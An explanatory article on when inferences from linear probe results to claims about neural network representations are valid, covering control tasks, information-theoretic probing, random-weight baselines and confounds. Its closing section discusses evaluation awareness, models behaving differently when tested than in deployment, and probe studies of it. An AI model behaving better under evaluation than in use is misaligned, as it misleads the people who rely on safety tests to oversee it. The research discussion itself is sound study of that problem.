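# When Chained Inferences from Linear Probes to Neural Network Representations Are Valid

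## Linear probes and the claims built on them

A linear probe is a small statistical model trained to predict some property of an input from the numbers inside a neural network. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. If the probe's predictions are also accurate on examples outside the training data, the property is *decodable*, which means that a model this simple can predict it from those numbers, at least on similar data.

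Probes take little compute, and researchers use them on language models, on image classifiers and in safety work, for instance to flag hidden harmful behaviour. Researchers usually conclude more than that a property can be decoded. They may infer that the network has learned the property, relies on it, or follows a certain procedure to reach its answers. A *chained inference* is an argument for such a conclusion that has two or more steps, the first of which is a probe result. Each later step depends on facts that the probe did not measure.

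### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, which are the same for every input, and passes on a new list. An *activation* is the list computed at a given layer for a given input, so it changes with the input. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In a large language model, that space often has several thousand dimensions.

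A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for each token position at each layer. Nearly all such models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, developed a way of looking at transformers that most later work has adopted. Each position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream at layer $\ell$ as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

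$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector that represents the token. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ adds, mostly by bringing in information from other positions. $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what a small feed-forward network adds, working on each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, whatever layer 3 added is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancelled it. A probe at layer 20 can therefore pick up information that no later layer uses.

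### Training a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, records the activation $h$ at one chosen layer and position, and pairs each activation with a label $y$. The network stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the probe learns. The probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ are all there is to learn. For classification, $g$ is the softmax function, which turns a score for each class into probabilities that add up to one. Training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. For regression, where the label is a number, $g$ leaves the score as it is, and training minimises the average squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$. With a single numerical label, $W$ is one vector, and the probe measures how far an activation extends along it. *Pretty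 Linear Liars* (2026) defines a probe's direction as that vector scaled to length one.

Researchers judge a probe by its score on held-out data. In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026), for example, each probe uses 4,096 examples for fitting, 2,048 for validation and 2,048 for the final test. The paper reports $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that the probe accounts for, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. For classification the usual score is accuracy, which should be reported with the chance level. With fifty equally common classes, for instance, guessing is right 2% of the time. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the result depends on the probe, the data used to train and test it, the network, and the data that trained the network. Researchers need a comparison to judge whether a score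 such as 87.8% is high or low.

A poor probe score is weak evidence that a feature is absent, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, since the information may be present in a form that no linear probe can recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent, equally rare features each equal 1 on a few inputs and 0 on the rest, and both are stored in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The sign of $h$ shows which feature is on, except in the rare case where both are. Yet the best linear prediction of either feature from $h$ has an $R^2$ of only one half, however rare the features are.

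### What probes were first for

*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces probing to neuroscience studies of the early 2000s that trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity. Several groups later brought the idea to artificial networks at about the same time. The best-known of their papers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), compares its probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure.

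They wanted to know how suitable each layer's activations were for classification, and to find faults in networks during training. Their networks classified images, and their probes predicted the same classes that the networks had learned to output. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with a thousand classes, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, with almost no increases along the way. They also built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half, and the probes showed that the first half was doing nothing useful.

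The error falls steadily because the layers change the form of the information until a linear classifier can use it. A layer can never contain more information about the image than the layer before it. If a picture shows a lion, the pixels already contain that information. Neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for the trap of assuming that a system recognises objects because a decoder can find them in its signals. As Ivanova and colleagues explain, a powerful enough decoder could find objects in the signals of the eye, although the eye does not recognise objects.

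Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit classifier before training, when its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. A random transformation can evidently make classes easier to separate, so good probe accuracy by itself does not show that the network learned anything from training.

They noted that the labels need not be the network's own classes, and that a set of probes could then answer the question "Is there any information about factor ___" in this part of the model. Most later work uses probes this way. Using other labels changes what a result can mean, because a network trained to classify digits must separate digits, but training a language model does not require it to linearly separate nouns from verbs, or true statements from false ones.

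### Six claims about one feature

A *feature* here is a property of the input, or of a step in solving the task, that a network might encode. Between a good probe score and a statement about what the network represents lie several claims that are easy to run together:

1. The probe predicts the label on held-out data.
2. The network has made the information available at that layer, so the probe's success is more than the probe's own work.
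3. The probe tracks the intended feature and not a *confound*, some other property that varies with the label in the data.
4. The network uses the feature: it has a causal effect on what the network goes on to compute or output.
5. The feature plays a particular part in a computation.
6. The network represents something about the world, or believes it.

The answer to "In which city was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" is London, and the unstated link is Mary Shelley. Suppose a researcher collects similar questions about many books and trains a probe to predict the author from a language model's activation at the last token of the title, halfway through the model. For the *Frankenstein* question, the probe predicts "Mary Shelley". If the probe performs well across the held-out questions, authors are decodable at that point in the model. The table lists some further conclusions that a reader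 might draw.

| Conclusion | Claim it needs | How it could fail although the probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The network has linked the title to its author by this layer. | 2 | The probe's training data included other questions about *Frankenstein*, and the probe learned to recognise the title. |
| The activation identifies the author. | 3 | The probe responds to "Gothic novel by a woman", and only one author in the data fits. |
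| The network draws on "Mary Shelley" to produce "London". | 4 | Later layers ignore the name, and the answer comes from a direct association between the book and the city. |
| The network looks up the author, then looks up her birthplace. | 5 | The name matters only because it makes any English city a likelier answer. |
| The network believes that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. | 6 | The probe gives the same answer when the text denies that she wrote it. |

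The design of the data determines what a probe's success can show. If the training questions mention only Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* and the test questions mention only her *Frankenstein*, the probe cannot succeed by memorising a title, though it might still succeed by recognising a style or a period. Control tasks, which use random labels, also check how much a probe can memorise.

However, a probe cannot show that the network uses the author's name, whatever labels are chosen. A probe only reads activations that the network has already computed, and the run would have gone the same way without it. It is therefore not an *intervention*, which is a change a researcher makes to activations during a run to see what changes downstream. Belinkov attributes the difficulty to the method's two separate stages. The network first learns its task, then the probe learns the label, and the original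 task plays no part in the second stage. Barez and colleagues give the example of information "left over" from earlier processing, which a probe can read even though later layers never use it.

Some recent work measures decodability and causal effect separately. *Pretty Linear Liars* uses "linearly decodable" only to mean low prediction error. It measures a direction's causal effect by moving the direction's value from one input's run into another's and recording how much the output changes. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* also follows its probes with an interchange intervention, which swaps part of an activation between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the task's known structure requires.

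Even a clear causal effect does not establish what role a feature plays in the computation. Ivanova and colleagues imagine removing part-of-speech information from an early layer. Performance drops, but the early layer may only pass that information to layers that process it several steps later. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies the same caution to attention heads, which move information between positions. Even if a head carries a decodable feature and affects the output, researchers need further interventions that test the proposed role before they assign it to the head.

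The wording of the last claim, about representation or belief, causes the most trouble. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, say that much probing work rests on the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. On that definition, claim 6 needs no further evidence, at least for "represents", but "represents" then means no more than "decodable". By contrast, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, hold that a probe that reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable there, but not that the model represents sentiment there or that the layer computes it.

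"Encodes" is also a risky word, because papers use it with different meanings. Joshi and colleagues count it among the words that imply more than a probe can show, while Barez and colleagues, writing in the same year, list "P is encoded" among the proper conclusions from a probe. A reader who finds the word in a third paper therefore cannot tell which meaning is intended.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods support. They took 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and placed each claim and its method on a three-step scale: association, intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. About 54% of the claims used language above the level of their method. In 12.4% the gap was two steps, typically a probe result reported as "the model encodes". Language models rated the claims, people checked some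 of the ratings, and agreement between the models was moderate. A more lenient coding lowers the 54% to 47%. Joshi and colleagues explicitly decline to infer from the phrasing that the underlying findings are wrong, but later papers can easily use an overstated claim as a premise.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar six-level scale, from "some decoder does better than a guess that ignores the activation" to "the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to". They warn that the levels do not form a chain of logical implications, and neither do the six claims above. For example, a later layer may use a feature that no linear probe recovers well, which would make claim 4 true and claim 1 false. The claims are numbered in the order researchers usually argue for them, and each needs its own evidence.

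### From an intermediate feature to a different conclusion

All six claims are about the same feature. Researchers also use a probe result as evidence about something else. They usually start with an *intermediate feature*, which would lie between input and output if the network solved the task the way they suppose. In a two-step question, this is the *bridge entity*, the unstated intermediate answer (Mary Shelley in the example).

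Decoding "Mary Shelley" from a network asked where the author of *Frankenstein* was born does not establish that the network answers in two steps, first identifying the author and then looking up her birthplace. Nor does it establish that correcting a wrong birthplace for Mary Shelley inside the network would also correct its answer to this question. That prediction holds only if the network uses the name to look up the birthplace and its answer depends mainly on that lookup. A network whose training texts often mention *Frankenstein* and London together could answer from that association alone. It might still compute the author's name, because the name helps predict much other text about the book.

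Adding a second probe doesn't show that the model computes one result from the other. Suppose "Mary Shelley" becomes decodable at layer 10 and "London" at layer 20. This order fits a two-step lookup, but it fits two independent lookups from the title equally well, if one of them takes longer. An influential argument about BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, relied on this kind of ordering. As Davies and Khakzar recount, researchers compared probe accuracy across BERT's layers and found surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. They concluded that BERT processes language in the same order as the older software pipelines linguists had designed by hand. The probes showed where each kind of information was easiest to decode, but not whether each stage used the output of the one before.

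*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) goes from probe accuracy to a claim about the network in a single sentence. Its probe predicts the final answer from the last token of a question, and the paper states that high accuracy at a layer "indicates the reasoning is complete" there. This follows only if the network itself has computed the answer by that layer and the probe just reads it.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar result. It examines CODI, a model that uses six internal "thought" vectors instead of written reasoning, on chained arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 49. Probes recover the intermediate result with high accuracy from all six vectors. The paper concludes that the intermediate information is available in these vectors, which doesn't establish that CODI uses it to get the final answer. Separate experiments on two-step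 questions examine this by changing the intermediate answer and observing the final one.

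## What probe accuracy shows about the network rather than the probe

A probe that distinguishes nouns from verbs in a language model's activations may succeed because of what the model learned in training, but there are three other explanations. First, the input already contains the information, since most words are nearly always the same part of speech. Second, a network with random weights may preserve that information and even make it easier to read, as Alain and Bengio saw in their untrained digit classifier. Third, the probe may learn the parts of speech itself. If the activation merely identifies the word "table", the probe can learn from its training labels that "table" is a noun. Researchers have developed a different check for each explanation.

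### Information that the input already contains

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $Z$ and an activation $h$, it is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has $h$. The network computes $h$ from the input $x$ alone. Anyone who has $x$ can therefore run the network, obtain $h$, and predict the label at least as well as someone who has only $h$. The *data-processing inequality* states this as

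$$I(Z;h) \le I(Z;x)$$

"The information is present at layer 12" is a weak claim, because the input text already contained that information, just as the pixels in a photo of a lion already contain the information needed to identify the lion.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) treats probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information $I(Z;h)$. A probe's average cross-entropy is never lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so subtracting that cross-entropy from $H(Z)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Better probes give tighter bounds, so the paper recommends the best-performing probe, however complex. It also proves that BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. The proof assumes only that BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences,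 so that the activations determine the sentence. Under that assumption, a perfect probe would measure only how much information sentences carry about their syntax, which is a fact about the language rather than about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its activations identify both the word and its context, but it did better in only five languages. In Turkish, the probes on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, compared with 0.23 for those on fastText. BERT's activations contained the information, but the probes could not learn to extract all of it from limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should rigorously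 define "ease of extraction", which they did not attempt.

Earlier that year, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a definition that fits the purpose. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define usable information as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$$

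Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that a predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve with access to $h$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest without it. The difference $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$ is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, and $R^2$ multiplied by the label's variance if it contains only linear regressions.

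Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, since unlimited computation could break the code. But a simple text classifier can find the topic only in the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. A network can likewise do useful work by making a property easier to predict. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this point in *Conditional probing* to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They agreed that the inequality makes mutual information uninformative here, and concluded that probing should not aim to estimate it.

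On this view, a network has made a feature available if a linear probe can predict it better from $h$ than from some plain encoding of the input. The usual test is to train one probe on each and subtract the scores. Hewitt and colleagues found that this difference can miss information that the plain encoding lacks. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Such words are rare, so the layer would score below the plain word vectors even though it holds exactly the information they lack. Their remedy, *conditional probing*, is to train one probe on the word vector and the activation together, train another on the word vector alone, and subtract the second score from the first.

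In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word fades, while the information supplied by context persists into much deeper layers.

Pimentel and Cotterell later revised their original argument in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They measure the information that a learner can extract after seeing a limited number of labelled examples, and prove that the data-processing inequality does not hold for this quantity. With unlimited data and a flexible enough learner, this quantity converges to ordinary mutual information and the original conclusion holds again. A statement about accessibility therefore needs to specify both the kind of probe and the amount of data.

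### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn by itself by training probes on labels that no network could have learned. Their *control task* for part-of-speech tagging assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and uses that tag wherever the word occurs, so "run" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, so the best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also appear in the probe's training data. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

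Hewitt and Liang used about 40,000 annotated English sentences and activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. ELMo has a word layer, which ignores context, and two context layers above it. The table gives results for the first context layer, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
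| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random task. A reader could not tell from the real-task scores alone that the larger probe was much better at memorising. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did. Linear probes can memorise too. This one, with 1,024 inputs and 45 outputs, had about 46,000 weights and scored 71.2% on the random task.

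Selectivity also complicated the comparison of layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second context layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because it can recognise words more easily there, and not because that layer represents parts of speech better.

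Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorisation is a normal part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the classifier with a learned prompt that makes the language model itself output the label, and questions the assumption that a control task with random tags measures the probe alone. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The assumption is doubtful because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activation identifies the word. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is easier to interpret when comparing two probes on one layer than when comparing two layers.

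A control task also rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will have the desired effect when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control assigns a random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the shuffled-label control, so position alone cannot explain their performance. The average advantage in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

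### Linear and non-linear probes

A non-linear probe can combine several features into one that the network never computed. Suppose a network trained on a board game records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move, and separately records whose turn it is. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is white's turn. No linear probe can compute this combination from the two recorded facts, but a probe with two hidden units can. Its success would show that colour can be computed from the activations, but the probe itself would have combined the two facts.

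Hewitt and Liang saw a possible case of this in their probes' errors. The non-linear probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the non-linear probe detected a sign of plurality and a sign of a proper noun separately and combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues think instead that the non-linear probe gives fewer misleading answers about what the activations contain, because it was more accurate overall. Hewitt and Liang want a probe to show what the network has already worked out, while Pimentel and colleagues want it to estimate everything that someone could work out from the network's activations.

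A linear probe can compute very little itself, which is the main reason to prefer it when the question is what the network has computed. But as Ivanova and colleagues point out, most steps from one layer to the next are non-linear, so later layers may be able to use information that no linear probe can read. A linear probe is therefore a conservative test of whether later layers can access information, and researchers who choose it for that purpose should say why they expect those layers to read information in a similar way.

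### Measuring the effort with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy, instead of choosing a probe size in advance. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, a short message is enough.

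In their *online code*, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch, since a label that the probe already considers likely costs few bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ classes and batches that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total length is

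$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i(y_j \mid h_j)} \; + \; t_1 \log_2 K$$

where $p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples gives to the correct label of example $j$. A probe that learns a rule from a few examples makes the message short. A probe that needs a separate example for each word makes it long, even if its final accuracy is the same. A second method, the *variational code*, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights in addition to those for the labels, and gave similar results.

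Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment on ELMo with a larger probe. On the word layer, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. This is possible because the random tag depends only on the word, whereas the real tag sometimes depends on the sentence. Description length, measured with the online code, was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. Across the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, the random tags had higher accuracy in eight but a shorter description length in none. Description length does not show whether the network or the probe is responsible for the accuracy in any single case, but it does separate a regularity that a probe can learn quickly from a list that it has to memorise.

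### Untrained networks

To measure how much random processing contributes, Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word layer with random ones. Probes for part of speech scored 91.3% on the word layer, 95.7% on the randomised context layers and 97.8% on the first trained context layer. The corresponding online codes were 462, 294 and 192 kilobits. More than half of the improvement over the word layer came from random processing, probably because the random layers mix in information about neighbouring words. A researcher who compared the trained network only with its input would have credited the whole improvement to training.

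Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that such false positives are widespread. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity because the standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result by giving 300 film reviews to a BERT with random weights. A simple probe on its activations predicted better than chance whether the reviews were positive.

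A probe can predict sentiment from a network with random weights because those weights still give each word its own vector, so the average of these vectors over a review roughly records which words it contains. The probe can then learn from its training labels that "awful" appears in negative reviews. The random network preserves information already in the input, and the probe learns how that information relates to sentiment.

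As a remedy, the paper proposes a hypothesis test. The researcher applies the same probing method to the trained network and to $B$ copies with freshly randomised weights, then calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained network, $T_b$ is its score on copy $b$, and the numerator counts the copies that do at least as well. A small value means that random networks rarely match the trained one.

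Méloux and colleagues compared probes on trained networks with probes on 20 copies with random weights. For sentiment, using 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. A third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. In this experiment, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already contained some geographic information. Probes on the final layers still did better than probes on the copies, so the trained layers had added something.

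With 20 copies, the smallest possible value of $\hat{p}$ is 1/21 (about 0.048), so a layer passes at the usual 5% threshold only if it beats every copy. A standard (Bonferroni) correction for testing twelve layers would require at least 239 copies. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, particularly since the gap to the random networks grew in the later layers. Passing the test shows that training made the label easier to read, but not why. Méloux and colleagues themselves call eliminating such artefacts a very low bar. They consider the deeper problem to be identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements equally well. Methods that use interventions can also give misleading results on random networks if the assumed link between network and algorithm is flexible enough.

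Barez and colleagues recommend both control tasks and comparisons with random representations, and neither can replace the other. The random BERT would pass a comparison with shuffled sentiment labels, because reviews contain words that indicate sentiment. It would fail only when compared with other random networks.

### When the problem is too hard for the probe

An argument from online discussions of AI safety could rule out all three alternative explanations at once. According to this argument, if a linear probe consistently retrieves the answer to a computationally hard problem, the network must have done nearly all the computation needed to solve it. Hard problems take a lot of computation, and a linear probe performs only a weighted sum.

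The standard example is factorisation. A researcher multiplies two large primes, $p$ and $q$, with $p$ the smaller, and gives the network only the product $N$. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the remainder when $p$ is divided by 3, which must be 1 or 2 because a large prime is not a multiple of 3. The remainder of $N$ is easy to compute, but it shows only whether $p$ and $q$ have the same remainder, so a guess about $p$ is still right about half the time. Nobody has publicly described a fast general method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers.

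Suppose the probe is right 99% of the time on new numbers. The input contains the answer, since $N$ determines $p$, but not in a form that a linear probe could use. A network with random weights would not make it readable either, so the trained network must have done the computation. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the usable information is close to zero in the input and high in the activation, just as it is before and after decryption.

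If the premises hold, the argument establishes that the network's computation gets from $N$ to something very close to $p$. The probe might still perform the last small step. The network need not represent the remainder as such, because it might have computed $p$ in some other form from which the remainder is easy to read. The result also does not show that the network uses the answer for anything.

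Memorised answers are the simplest way for the premises to fail. If the network's training data included a table of products and their factors, the network could look up $p$ with little computation instead of factoring the product. The probe could also memorise answers if the same numbers appeared in its training and test sets. Testing on new numbers prevents both problems. There are more than $10^{97}$ primes with a hundred digits, so a product of two chosen at random will almost certainly be new.

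Leaks in the input are harder to exclude. If the program that generates the data always chooses $q$ as the next prime after $p$, then $p$ is the largest prime below $\sqrt{N}$, which is easy to find. If it often chooses a small $p$, trial division will solve many cases. The answer may also appear elsewhere in the prompt, or the researcher may have taken the activation from a position after the model wrote the factors. In each case, the factors in the data are easy to obtain even though factoring is hard in general. The same caution applies to the knapsack problem of finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It is hard in general, but simple rules of thumb often find a good answer, and a probe might be decoding the result of such a rule.

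These possibilities matter more as the problem gets harder. A transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and known methods for factoring very large numbers need far more. If a probe succeeded on 600-digit products from a single pass, a leak would therefore be a more likely explanation than a network that can factor them. The argument is most convincing when the network could solve the problem but the probe could not, the test cases are new, and accuracy is reported separately for easy and hard cases.

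Most probed features, such as parts of speech or sentiment, are not hard in this sense, so the argument barely applies to them. But a similar argument can work when the probe lacks knowledge rather than computing power. If a probe trained on questions about *The Last Man* predicts "Mary Shelley" for *Frankenstein*, and is not just recognising a style or period, the network must have supplied the link between her and the book. Even if the network memorised the answer, the conclusion holds, because it is only that the network stored the fact and retrieved it.

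## Whether the probe tracks the intended feature or a correlate

Control tasks and comparisons with untrained networks can show that a probe's success depends on something the trained network computed, but that may not be the feature named in the label. Labels usually come from how a researcher collected the examples, and the groups of examples rarely differ in only one property. For instance, a researcher studying two kinds of reasoning may take examples of each from a different *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions. The benchmarks will also differ in subject, vocabulary, length and layout, and a probe can use any of these confounds to predict the label.

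A probe that reads a confound instead of the intended feature can still have high held-out accuracy, because held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples. If the confound agrees with the label in 98% of the collection, a probe that reads only the confound scores about 98% on both sets. A larger test set from that collection only makes the accuracy estimate more precise.

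The way a researcher splits the data can also hide a confound. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) probes for a hidden concept trained into copies of a language model. Each of the five concepts has only four copies, and activations from one copy can appear in both the training and test sets. The paper acknowledges that the probe may partly recognise individual copies. Holding out whole copies for testing would prevent this.

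A confound can mislead a probe even when the network encodes the intended feature perfectly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives a mathematical argument that it is difficult to train a classifier that makes no use of correlated features. A small example shows one reason. Let the intended feature $f$ and the confound $c$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the activation be $h = (f, 3c)$, so that the confound takes up more of it. In the training data, both always equal the label $y$. The probe's score is then

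$$w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 = (w_1 + 3w_2)\,y$$

and the data constrain only the sum $w_1 + 3w_2$. Researchers usually add a penalty on $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ to keep the weights small. For any given sum, the penalty is lowest when $w_2 = 3w_1$. On a new example with $f = 1$ and $c = -1$, the score is $w_1 - 9w_1 = -8w_1$, which is negative, so the probe's answer follows the confound. This probe is right on every example like its training data and wrong on every example where the feature and the confound disagree.

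### Evaluation awareness and the format of prompts

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's sensitivity to being tested. It matters for safety because test results mislead if a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use (deployment). Researchers have looked for it with probes that separate benchmark questions from user messages to chatbots. But benchmark questions often follow a rigid template, such as four lettered options, and user messages rarely do.

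Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format (benchmark or casual) from context (evaluation or deployment) with a two-by-two design. The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable messages as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. Devbunova trained the probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only ordinary benchmark questions and original ShareGPT messages for the *standard* probe and all four sets for the *paired* probe. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

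| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Casual | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

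The standard probe's labels follow the format in all four rows. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the two training sets for length. Tone does not explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the ShareGPT messages "evaluation" when DeepSeek-V3 made them formal and academic without adding a template. However, the probe was sensitive to a small flaw in the rewrites that did add a template. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some of them, and the probe labelled only 55–70% of all the templated rewrites "evaluation" until Devbunova removed those answers.

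The 94.5% counts as a mistake only because the label records where a prompt came from. A chat message rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test question, and a model might treat it as one. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026) asked models directly whether Devbunova's prompts came from evaluation or deployment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, also classified by format and was wrong about nearly all the deployment prompts in benchmark form.

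Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to explain their judgements about whether a prompt was an evaluation. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, compared with about 60% in models with around 12 billion. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that stated reasons may not match what a model computes. Still, the standard probe might be detecting the model's own judgement, which the model bases on format. Devbunova's result rules out that this probe detects evaluation regardless of the prompt's format, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects the format itself or the model's judgement based on it.

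Devbunova concludes from the paired probe's results that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. But the probe could have got the same results by recognising the typical topics and requests in ShareGPT, because every deployment prompt, original or rewritten, began as a ShareGPT message and no evaluation prompt did. Such a probe would classify all four sets correctly without any information about testing. Devbunova tested the paired probe on a random fifth of the same pooled data, where the source predicts the label just as well, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. A random split can also put a message in the training data and its rewrite in the test data.

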